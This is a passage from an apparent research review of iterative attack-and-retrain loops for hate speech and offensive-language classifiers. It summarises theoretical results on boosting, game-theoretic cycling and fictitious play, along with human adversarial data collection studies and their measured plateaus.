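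Shirali and colleagues describe another design, boosting, in which the error has no floor. Each round trains a new classifier on posts weighted by how badly the current combination of classifiers handles them, then adds it to the combination. After t rounds, the error is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2). With ε = 0.1, that bound falls below 0.00125 after 21 rounds and continues towards zero. Boosting has no floor because it can keep raising the weight of a single post that the combination keeps getting wrong. But the developer must reweight the entire distribution of possible posts after every round and draw new samples from it, which the researchers consider impractical.

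### Simulated runs

Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on two public datasets to see how often bad sequences occur. The datasets were CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a base model on each dataset and kept only the examples it labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then alternated between training a new classifier and giving more weight to the examples it got wrong. They repeated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

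On both datasets, the majority vote's error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing well or poorly tended to stay that way.

The researchers also checked whether the poor runs resembled their constructed sequence. For each run, they took the errors that pairs of early classifiers shared and calculated how many of them the vote also made. After four rounds on CIFAR-10, this score correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25. After six rounds on SNLI, it correlated at 0.68 with the final error. The vote's error at those early rounds predicted the final error poorly. Shared errors therefore seem to be a cause of stalling, though they explain only part of the difference between runs.

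The networks were small, with 40,000 parameters for the photographs and 120,000 for the sentences, so a larger model might learn the remaining examples. The simulations also involved no attackers. The "annotators" were a program that looked up errors in a fixed dataset and could not write new examples.

### Attackers who leave the distribution

The same restriction applies to the theorems, which concern error on a fixed D. Someone who invents a code word writes posts that had almost no weight in D, so even a classifier with zero error on D might miss all of them. The floor of 0.00125 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for an attacker's success rate.

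*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) comes closer to this situation. In one of its models, ordinary examples arrive one at a time, and an attacker who knows the current classifier may alter each one. The learner doesn't know which alterations are possible. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered example and its true label, and updates the classifier. The paper bounds the total number of successful attacks, not the success rate in any round.

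Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate rules labels every possible post correctly, and that the classifier takes a majority vote of the candidates. Each time an attack succeeds, at least half of the remaining candidates must have been wrong, and the learner discards them. After at most ten successful attacks, only the correct rule is left. For infinite collections of rules, the corresponding limit is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

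This result is much stronger than a plateau, because successful attacks eventually stop. But it requires that some available rule withstands every permitted attack, and that the dimension is finite. Even a single cut-off on a continuous score fails the second condition, because the attacker can always choose a score between the highest known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be harmful, and the learner can be wrong every time. Montasser and colleagues say that their methods may be hard to implement, and that no comparable guarantee was known for ordinary adversarial training.

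### Cycles in the game

In game theory, the attacker's moves depend on the classifier's, and rounds of attack and retraining may never converge. Suppose people can disguise abuse with misspellings or sarcasm, and a cap on false positives lets the classifier be strict about only one of these at a time. A disguised post gets through if the classifier is strict about the other disguise, and is caught otherwise.

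If developers retrain only on the latest attack, attackers can alternate between the two disguises indefinitely, as in the earlier example of forgetting, and every disguised post will get past the classifier. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, because one side always gains by switching. Without the cap, a classifier could learn both disguises from pooled data, and the cycle would end.

A loop can cycle even when the game has a fixed equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an input. Suppose one feature averages +0.01 for harmful posts and −0.01 for acceptable ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02 in either direction. If the classifier treats high values as a sign of harm, the attacker lowers the feature in harmful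 posts and raises it in acceptable ones, which swaps the averages to −0.01 and +0.01. Retraining on these posts reverses the feature's weight, so the attacker now shifts the feature the other way, and the averages become +0.03 and −0.03. The next retraining reverses the weight again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough features of this kind, and under some further conditions, the classifier's weights never settle.

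Yet the game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the weak feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both classes, and the classifier ignores the feature. The loop doesn't reach this solution because the attacker makes the largest useful change instead of this small one, and the classifier then learns from that change.

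Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one dependable feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating attack and retraining produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered examples and 0% under attack. Training directly against the worst-case attack, using a formula that accounts for how the attack changes with the classifier, gave 70% on both. On handwritten zeros and ones, the direct method reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth step, compared with 20% for the alternating method.

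The amount of training between attacks also made a large difference. With a single gradient step after each attack, the two methods did about equally well on the handwritten digits. With one more step, the alternating method lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack, and with two more it lost almost 20. Image researchers usually compute a new attack for every gradient step, but developers of abuse classifiers usually retrain fully before the next attack, which is closer to the unstable case. Cumulative training should reduce the swings, though, because it keeps earlier attacks in the data.

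### Mixing and averaging

The two-disguise game is stable only when both sides choose at random, with set probabilities. If the platform picks one of the two classifiers at random for each post, half of the disguised posts pass, whichever disguise attackers use. If attackers also choose at random, the platform can't improve by favouring either classifier. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium.

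Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example in which an attacker can make either of two fixed classifiers wrong on every input, but an even random mix of the two is wrong on only three-quarters. They then prove that when attackers can move each input by a limited distance, randomised classifiers and randomised attacks always have an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. An exact best mix of classifiers may not exist. They also give algorithms for finding a good mix, but their theorem doesn't show that an ordinary attack-and-retrain loop would find one.

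Choosing a classifier at random offers little protection if people can resubmit a post, because a 50% chance of getting through on each try becomes 97% over five tries. To prevent this, the platform would have to use the same classifier for every version of a post, and would need some way of recognising those versions.

Averaging over the past is one way for players to find the right probabilities. In the procedure known as fictitious play, each side chooses its best response to everything the other side has done so far, rather than to the latest move. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every two-player game with finitely many choices in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The two-disguise game begins as follows if attackers move first in each round and both sides resolve ties in favour of misspellings:

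| Round | Attack | Classifier is strict about | Attacks so far (misspelling–sarcasm) | Classifiers so far (misspelling–sarcasm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misspelling | Misspelling | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| 2 | Sarcasm | Misspelling | 1–1 | 2–0 |
| 3 | Sarcasm | Sarcasm | 1–2 | 2–1 |
| 4 | Sarcasm | Sarcasm | 1–3 | 2–2 |
| 5 | Misspelling | Sarcasm | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| 6 | Misspelling | Misspelling | 3–3 | 3–3 |

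The individual choices never stop changing, but their proportions settle. After 100 rounds, the attacks are split 49–51 and the classifiers 50–50. The best attack succeeds 50% of the time against a classifier drawn at random from those 100, and an attack drawn at random from the 100 succeeds 49% of the time against the best classifier. The one-percentage-point gap between these rates measures the distance from equilibrium.

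Cumulative training resembles only the defender's half of this procedure. The classifier learns from all past attacks, but attackers respond to the version currently online, not to the record of old versions. In the two-disguise game, the pooled training data still converges to an even split. But the current classifier is strict about just one disguise, so attackers choose the other and succeed 100% of the time in every later round. To get the benefit of averaging, the platform would have to keep its old classifiers and draw from them at random.

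Fictitious play can also be very slow. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that in simple games like this one, whose payoffs lie on the diagonal of a table, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, if ties are broken in a fixed order. Theorists had long conjectured that this rate holds for all games of the kind Robinson studied. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a game of ten choices per side, in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed games with rates of t^(−1/4), t^(−1/5) and so on without limit. The t^(−1/4) rate requires only 20 choices per side. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100 rounds at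 the conjectured rate, 1,000 at t^(−1/3) and 10,000 at t^(−1/4). Automated attacks might run for that many rounds, but human attackers can't.

### Where abuse classifiers break the assumptions

Robinson's theorem applies only to games with a finite list of strategies. People who post abuse can write anything, and they add new slang and new targets between rounds, so the game changes. Researchers can make the game finite by fixing the list of attacks and defences. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this with known attacks and defences on images, and uses linear programming to compute an approximate equilibrium among them. The solution shows how best to combine the listed defences against the listed attacks, but gives no guarantee against attacks missing from the list. Meunier and colleagues allow infinitely many attacks, but each must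 stay within a fixed distance of the original input and keep its label, and neither condition holds for text in general.

The theorem also requires a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the platform. A false positive harms the platform and its users but may not benefit the attacker. The time attackers spend on each disguise is a loss to them but not an equal gain for the platform. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) gives the two sides separate gains and losses, and finds that an equilibrium in which both randomise exists only under certain conditions. Outside zero-sum games, averaging may not converge either. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. Fictitious play can fail to converge even in games with two choices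 per side if players break ties in the wrong way, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

Finally, each side must find its best response every time. Human attackers submit the first trick that works, and retraining a neural network gives a good classifier rather than the best one. These imperfect responses can slow the loop or prevent it from settling, but experiments by Balcan and colleagues suggest that they can also help, since small steps kept their classifier from overcorrecting. However, Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best solution when gradient training is used on a simple regression problem and the attacker always finds the worst permitted change. A constant step size can guarantee this progress when there is no attacker and the data contains no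 noise.

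## Human attackers against hate speech and offensive language classifiers

Real annotators overlook errors, improve with practice and disagree about what counts as hate, unlike the attackers in most theoretical models. Researchers have run attack-and-retrain loops with human attackers against hate speech and offensive language classifiers at least four times. Each run lasted three or four rounds, but one continued where another had stopped, making a combined series of seven rounds.

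### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

The crowdworkers recruited by Dinan and colleagues could earn up to five points, one for each offensive message that got past the classifiers. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

To test whether any extra training data would have had the same effect, the researchers asked crowdworkers to write another 3,000 offensive messages, this time without trying to fool a classifier. They trained a second series of classifiers on these messages in steps of 1,000. The training data for both series also included the original Wikipedia comments and nine safe chat messages for every offensive one. The scores below are F1 for the offensive class, a 0-to-100 measure that falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags safe ones.

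| Test messages | Classifier trained on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | Classifier trained on 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offensive messages | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

Training on more ordinary messages did not steadily improve the classifier's performance on the hardest attacks, those from round 3. It scored 12.3 after 1,000 messages, 17.1 after 2,000 and 13.7 after 3,000. The comparison somewhat favours the attack-trained classifier, because its test messages came from the same rounds as its training data, but the gap between the two classifiers is too wide for this to explain all of it.

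The language of the attacks also changed. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the attacks in round 3. Annotators who read a sample from round 1 without knowing each message's source found more figurative language than in the ordinary messages (19% against 11%) and more messages that required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%).

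Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation between two people and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. For example, one speaker mentions that they love to read, and the worker answers that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply is harmless by itself, and the classifier from round 3 had learned only from single messages. The workers' average score rose again, to 2.89. The size of this rebound is uncertain because they also report that 76.8% of replies got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that rate would give a score of about 4.7.

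Retraining on 3,000 of these replies helped most when the classifier was also given the conversation. That version scored 66.4 on new replies, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply. Further rounds of single messages could have brought the workers' score below 1.6 without improving the classifier's performance on replies in context.

### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen and colleagues used 20 trained annotators instead of crowdworkers and collected far more entries, 41,255 in all, of which 54% were hateful. Their starting classifier was trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool it. From round 2 on, half the entries were original and half were perturbations, in which an annotator changed an existing entry just enough to reverse its label, for instance by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Annotators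 wrote the perturbations without seeing the classifier's predictions.

After each round, the researchers set aside a tenth of the entries for testing. About half of each test set came from annotators whose work never appeared in the training data. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Training data | Test entries, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
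| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1 doubled the score on round 1 entries but did not improve the scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 raised the scores on both later rounds by about 14 points. Adding round 3 then lowered the round 3 score and raised the round 4 score by only about one point each, and scores varied by nearly as much between repeated training runs.

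Most of the final performance on later attacks came from the round 2 data. A classifier trained only on that round's roughly 8,000 entries, without the public datasets, scored 77.4 on round 3 and 74.9 on round 4. One trained only on round 1, which had slightly more entries, scored 47.7 and 52.4. Round 2 was the first in which annotators worked from a list of known weak points and wrote perturbations, so the kind of entries they wrote seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds.

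### Why the last step was flat

The error rate levelled off over the last two rounds (54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8%, 27.7%), but the changing instructions and source material and the annotators' growing experience could have offset a real improvement in the classifier. The test scores in the table are partial evidence that the slowdown was real. Retraining on round 3 raised the classifier's score on round 4 entries by only 1.2 points, and a large improvement should have raised it more. However, this test is biased against the newer classifier, because annotators wrote the round 4 entries while trying to fool it, so its errors are over-represented.

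The total error rate stayed level between rounds 3 and 4 because the rate fell on hateful entries and rose on acceptable ones. The error rate fell for four of the five types of hate that annotators recorded. For animosity, which covers implicit or mocking abuse, it fell from 53.8% to 44.5%. Weighted by the number of entries of each type, the rate for all hateful entries fell from about 35% to 32%. Half the entries in both rounds were acceptable, so the error rate on those must have risen from about 20% to 24%. (The paper's text gives these two rates for the opposite classes, but only this reading fits the figures for each type.) In round 4, the researchers had also asked annotators to look for difficult acceptable posts, which may explain the rise.

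The large early fall in the error rate, from 54.7% to 34.3%, also needs careful interpretation because it compares two different mixtures of entries. Round 1 had no perturbations, but the later figures include them, since the 36.6% error rate the researchers report over all four rounds works out only if perturbations are counted.

Staffing also complicates the results. Ten annotators worked for twelve weeks, and another ten joined only for the final four, so newcomers probably wrote some of the last attacks. In round 2, the classifier did well when the same annotators had written its training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially on entries by people whose work was not in its training data. It had partly learned the habits of a small team, so some of the fall in the error rate may reflect that familiarity, and people outside the team might have found the same classifier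 easier to fool.

### What HateCheck can show

HateCheck is a measure that stayed the same throughout. It contains 3,728 short test posts in 29 groups. Eighteen groups cover different ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 cover acceptable posts that resemble it, such as replies that quote hate to condemn it. Its designers chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 NGO workers.

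Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for Vidgen and colleagues' starting classifier to 95% for the classifier annotators attacked in round 4. Accuracy on acceptable posts fell temporarily after training on round 1, when the classifier recognised 91% of the hateful posts but only 67% of the acceptable ones. The round 1 data was 65% hateful, while later rounds were evenly balanced. The classifier attacked in round 4 recognised 95% of the hateful posts and 93% of the acceptable ones.

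Annotators still fooled that classifier with 27.7% of their entries, so a high HateCheck score is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against someone looking for new weaknesses. HateCheck isn't fully independent of the training data either. The list of weak points given to annotators in round 2 covers many of the weaknesses HateCheck tests. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, Vidgen and colleagues found that 21 entries, only 0.05% of the dataset, matched HateCheck posts, but a search for identical wording can't detect posts that express the same idea in different words.

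HateCheck also leaves little room for modern systems to improve. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Sol each dataset's definition of hate speech but no task-specific training. It reached a macro F1 of 97.6 on HateCheck and 89.7 on the combined test entries from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds. Attacks that people wrote against a 2020 classifier are fairly easy for a 2026 model. But nobody in this study tried to fool GPT-6 Sol, and its training data may have included the entries, which are public.

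In the same evaluation, Paschalides and colleagues found that the official split of the four-round dataset puts many perturbations in the training portion and the entries they came from in the test portion, or the reverse. They had to remove 14.7% of the training texts to eliminate this overlap. The scores in the table above are therefore most trustworthy for rounds that the classifier had not yet trained on.

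### Three more rounds, with emoji

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) began with a classifier trained on all four of these rounds and numbered its own rounds 5 to 7. Ten trained annotators wrote about 2,000 entries a week for three weeks, half of them perturbations. Every entry had to contain at least one emoji. An emoji can replace the name of a group, a threatening verb or some letters of a slur, and adding a disgusted face can turn a neutral sentence into an insult.

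In round 5, the error rate on original entries jumped by 35 percentage points, to more than 60%. That was higher than in round 1, before the classifier had learned from any attacks. Retraining once brought the rate down by 24 points, and retraining again lowered it by only one more. Scores on fixed tests followed the same pattern:

| Classifier | F1, emoji entries | F1, text entries from rounds 1–4 | Accuracy, emoji test suite | Accuracy, HateCheck |
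|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 49.0 | 84.7 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| After round 5 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 87.9 | 96.1 |
| After round 6 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 95.5 |
| After round 7 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 96.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first 2,000 entries. The small later changes could be due to chance, since there were only 593 emoji test entries and the researchers trained each classifier once. HateCheck contains no emoji-based hate, and the starting classifier's 95.6% did not predict how badly it would do in round 5.

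The annotators' tactics changed over the three weeks. At first they often replaced group names or slurs with emoji. By round 7 the classifier recognised those substitutions, and annotators turned to irony and mockery. Animosity rose from 3.7% to 14.1% of all entries. But even with repeated retraining, the classifiers made little progress on simple neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman", which they often flagged even without an emoji.

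The seven rounds contain two plateaus with a large jump between them. The team and the type of neural network also changed before round 5, so the comparison with round 4 isn't exact. Still, the low scores on emoji entries show that the first plateau depended on the kind of attack annotators had been making. Its level did not predict how the classifier would respond to a method that was rare in earlier data.

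### A different method in every round

A person trying to fool a classifier can run out of ideas. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to prevent this by changing the data collection method in each of four rounds. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 German examples, 42.4% of them hate speech.

- In round 1, seven annotators wrote attacks freely, as in the earlier studies.
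- In round 2, the researchers translated English attacks from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, kept the ones that the German classifier got wrong, and had annotators check them. Annotators could also write new entries inspired by the translations.
- In round 3, the classifier processed a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so most of these were probably false positives. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, and only 48 turned out to be hateful.
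- In round 4, annotators took examples that the classifier had found difficult and rewrote them to reverse the label.

The researchers selected the translations and newspaper sentences because the classifier got them wrong, so an error rate for all of this material would mean little. The entries that annotators wrote and submitted themselves come closest to being comparable across rounds. The classifier misclassified 41.3% of these in round 1, 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4. There were only 138 such entries in round 2 and 160 in round 4, too few to tell whether the rate was still falling between those rounds.

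The classifier's macro F1 on GAHD's test examples rose from 62.3 to 82.2 over the four rounds, and the early rounds contributed most. To compare the rounds' methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from one round at a time to the original training data. They repeated this with ten random samples and measured accuracy on the German version of HateCheck, where the original classifier scored 76.8%.

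| Added training examples | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 (free writing) | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 (mostly translations) | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 (newspaper sentences) | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 (mostly reversed labels) | +1.3 |
| 800 drawn from all four rounds | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 |

The mixed sample produced four-fifths of the full gain with about a tenth of the data. One reason is that a single round can contain mostly hateful or mostly acceptable examples. Almost three-quarters of the round 2 examples were hateful, and training on them made the classifier flag more neutral statements about minority groups. Nearly all the round 3 examples were acceptable, and training on them raised accuracy on those neutral statements by 45 points but lowered accuracy on direct threats by 27. Balance can't be the only reason, though,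 because round 1 had about the same proportion of hate speech as the full dataset and still added just 2.8 points.

Variety seems to account for much of the rest. If so, a loop that uses the same method in every round may level off because that method's examples no longer improve the classifier, even though other examples still could. GAHD can't establish this directly because every round used a new method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of coming later in the series.

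### Annotator disagreement across rounds

In Vidgen and colleagues' study, annotators agreed less about the labels in later rounds. For original entries, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. The number of entries that needed an expert's decision rose from 760 to 981, then fell slightly to 967.

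Subtler hate probably explains much of the fall in agreement. Animosity made up 15% of the hateful entries in round 2, 24% in round 3 and 29% in round 4, and annotators tend to disagree more about it than about open threats. But the alpha values may overstate the disagreement about whether an entry is hateful. Annotators could also flag an entry because they found it unrealistic or thought it was a different type of hate, and the calculation treated every flag as a rejection of the label.

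In the label-noise theorem of Shirali and colleagues, contested posts build up among the errors that annotators return. The fall in agreement is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the instructions had also pushed annotators towards subtler material.

Annotator agreement didn't fall in the other two hate speech projects. Kirk and colleagues used a different measure, Randolph's kappa, which was 0.903, 0.902 and 0.913 for original entries in their three rounds, even though animosity became more common. Goldzycher and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which was 0.83 in round 1, 0.99 for the few new entries in round 2, and 0.89 in round 4. The levels aren't comparable across measures, but neither series shows the steep decline that Vidgen and colleagues found.

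Both projects told annotators to write entries that were clearly hateful or clearly acceptable. Goldzycher and colleagues also tightened their definitions after round 1, because annotators had disagreed about, for example, whether migrants from France or the United States count as a protected group. An expert then corrected the earlier labels. Rules like these give cleaner training data and a more reliable error rate, but they also leave borderline posts out of the attack-and-retrain rounds, and users of a real platform will keep writing such posts.

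### Predicting later attacks from earlier ones

If people's later attacks resemble their earlier ones, developers could generate the next round by computer instead of paying to collect it. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the four-round hate speech dataset in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They trained a text generator on the human attacks from round 2, added its output to a classifier's training data, which already included rounds 1 and 2, and tested the classifier on the human attacks from rounds 3 and 4.

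They compared two ways of imitating people. In direct imitation, the generator receives the first half of an attack and its label, and learns to write the second half. The other method adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards text with the intended label. This second generator mostly recombines phrases from attacks it has seen. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort, and produced the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

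The researchers measured hate speech detection by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful entry a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training data added to rounds 1 and 2 | AUC, round 2 | AUC, round 3 | AUC, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Word swaps by TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
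| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with steering | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Adding imitated attacks to the training data clearly helped against the round they imitated. On later rounds, only the steered version did better than training without extra data, and its gains of 0.02 are about the size of the standard errors from three training runs. The results were much stronger on the sentence task, where attacks generated from the first round raised accuracy on the second from 32.5% to 43.4%, and on the third from 29.4% to about 40%. So there is some evidence that human attackers are predictable, but little of it comes from hate speech.

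Generated attacks could be more useful for training even when fewer of them had correct labels. On the sentence task, Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and judged that 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of the TextFooler examples and 39% of the direct imitations had the right label. Yet direct imitation improved accuracy on later rounds far more than TextFooler did. They call this surprising and leave the explanation open. They measured accuracy on test sets with three possible answers, so their result doesn't rule out that an abuse classifier trained on wrong labels would produce more false positives.

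The classifier trained only on rounds 1 and 2 did slightly better on rounds 3 and 4 than on new entries from round 2, so the later human attacks were no harder for it than the earlier ones. But annotators wrote all of these attacks against other classifiers, and nobody attacked the retrained versions. People attacking a retrained version could have dropped the tactics it had learned from the imitations and tried others, as Kirk and colleagues' annotators did when their emoji substitutions stopped working.

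## Longer human-attack runs and tests on ordinary data

The hate speech and offensive language studies stopped after three or four rounds and tested mostly on further attacks or on posts chosen to be difficult. They therefore don't show what a longer run would achieve, or whether training on attacks helps with text that nobody wrote to fool a classifier. Researchers have studied both questions on other language tasks, where people agree more readily on the right answer.

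### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues ran the loop for 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a sentence definitely follows from a passage. The passages were ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books. Crowdworkers wrote ten sentences at a time about one paragraph, some that followed from it and some that didn't.

Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences per round. One group worked without a model, another worked against a fixed model, and the third worked against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything that group had written so far. Workers who faced a model saw its prediction after each sentence, and they earned a bonus if the sentence fooled it and other workers confirmed the label.

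In round 20, for example, a worker with no model to fool wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage nearly states outright. A worker facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. That follows only from the passage's description of his father as the third of ten children, and the model got it wrong.

The researchers trained the same type of network on each of the three collections and tested it on 979 new sentences about the ten passages. Eight specialists, three of whom co-wrote the study, had written these sentences without trying to fool a model. After four rounds, the network trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate, but its accuracy soon levelled off while the other two kept improving and overtook it. After 20 rounds, the network trained on attacks against the updated model got 84.4% of the test sentences right. It made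 26% fewer errors than the network trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The network trained on attacks against the fixed model scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Sentences left after label checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
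| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a network that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Test accuracy of a different network (ALBERT) trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Training on the attacks produced the better network, even though more of them failed the label checks, which left about 10% fewer examples to learn from. The attacks also cost roughly twice as much per sentence as ordinary sentences, and early in the run they were less useful.

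The fourth row of the table shows how well a network scores when it sees only the sentence and not the passage. A high score means that the data contain shortcuts, because the wording alone often reveals the answer. By this measure, the attacks contain fewer shortcuts than the ordinary sentences, but part of the difference comes from the balance of labels. Always answering "doesn't follow" would score about 59% on the ordinary sentences and 55% on the attacks against the updated model. Relative to those baselines, the gap shrinks from about six points to two.

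Progress was levelling off by round 20, but after about 700 training sentences on each passage, the network still made more than twice as many errors as people did. People got 93.2% of the test sentences right, so wrong labels can't account for most of the network's remaining errors. ALBERT did slightly better with the same data, which suggests that the network, rather than the attacks, caused some of the shortfall. However, training ALBERT on the attacks against the updated model cut its errors by only 16% compared with training it on ordinary sentences. Some of the attacks' value may have been specific to the network that the workers were trying to fool.

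### What the ten passages make possible

With only ten passages, the researchers could finish a round for all three groups in about a day. The model also improved quickly because each round added dozens of sentences about every passage. Wallace and colleagues meant this to imitate, on a small scale, a run that would take years on unrestricted text.

Comparing this study with work on abuse by number of rounds can be misleading. All 20 rounds against the updated model produced 11,000 sentences, about a quarter of what annotators wrote in the four-round hate speech study. Ordinary data was ahead early on, after 2,200 sentences on ten passages, but developers can't use that result to estimate how many rounds an abuse classifier would need before attacks became the better training data.

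The passages also never changed, much as if a content moderation classifier only judged replies to the same ten posts. Workers could think of new inferences about Faraday's family, but they couldn't introduce a new subject, whereas people who post abuse can. The experiment is therefore a fairly good match for the three-round theorem, which assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but a poor match for a social media platform. The plateau means that more sentences about those ten passages had stopped helping much, but we can infer little from it about where accuracy would level off on posts about any subject.

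Tests on other material support this narrower reading. The researchers tested the three networks from round 20 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on overlapping words, and on part of MNLI, a large collection from many genres. All three did about as well as the original model, which had not been trained on any of the new sentences. Twenty rounds of attacks had improved performance on the ten passages, but not measurably on inference elsewhere.

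The experiment also doesn't cover contested cases, because the strict label checks kept them out of the training data and the researchers dropped test sentences that too many people got wrong. Even for clear cases, overall accuracy gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, though a platform may consider one worse than the other.

### When attacks make poor training data

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that a single round can produce the opposite result. They showed crowdworkers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write questions and highlight the answers. They randomly assigned workers to write ordinary questions, try to fool BERT, or try to fool ELECTRA. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages for the same basic pay, so their questions should differ only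 because some workers had a model to fool. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built three training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions on each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second contained a random sample of all the questions workers had written to fool it, successful or not, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a related network, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

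| Training questions | Test: questions written to fool RoBERTa | Test: DROP | Test: SQuAD | Test: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Sample of all attempted attacks | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 47.0% |

Training on attacks helped with questions people wrote to fool RoBERTa in an earlier study. It also helped on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning whose questions also had to fool a model. Training on ordinary questions worked better for SQuAD and TriviaQA, two widely used question collections. When the researchers trained BERT itself, ordinary questions did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets, often by more than ten percentage points.

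The choice of questions explains some of this loss. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and names, so workers had a financial reason to avoid them. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions and 50 successful attacks began with "when". Questions that needed numerical reasoning were more common among the attacks. A network trained on the attacks therefore got less practice with the simple questions that make up much of the outside datasets.

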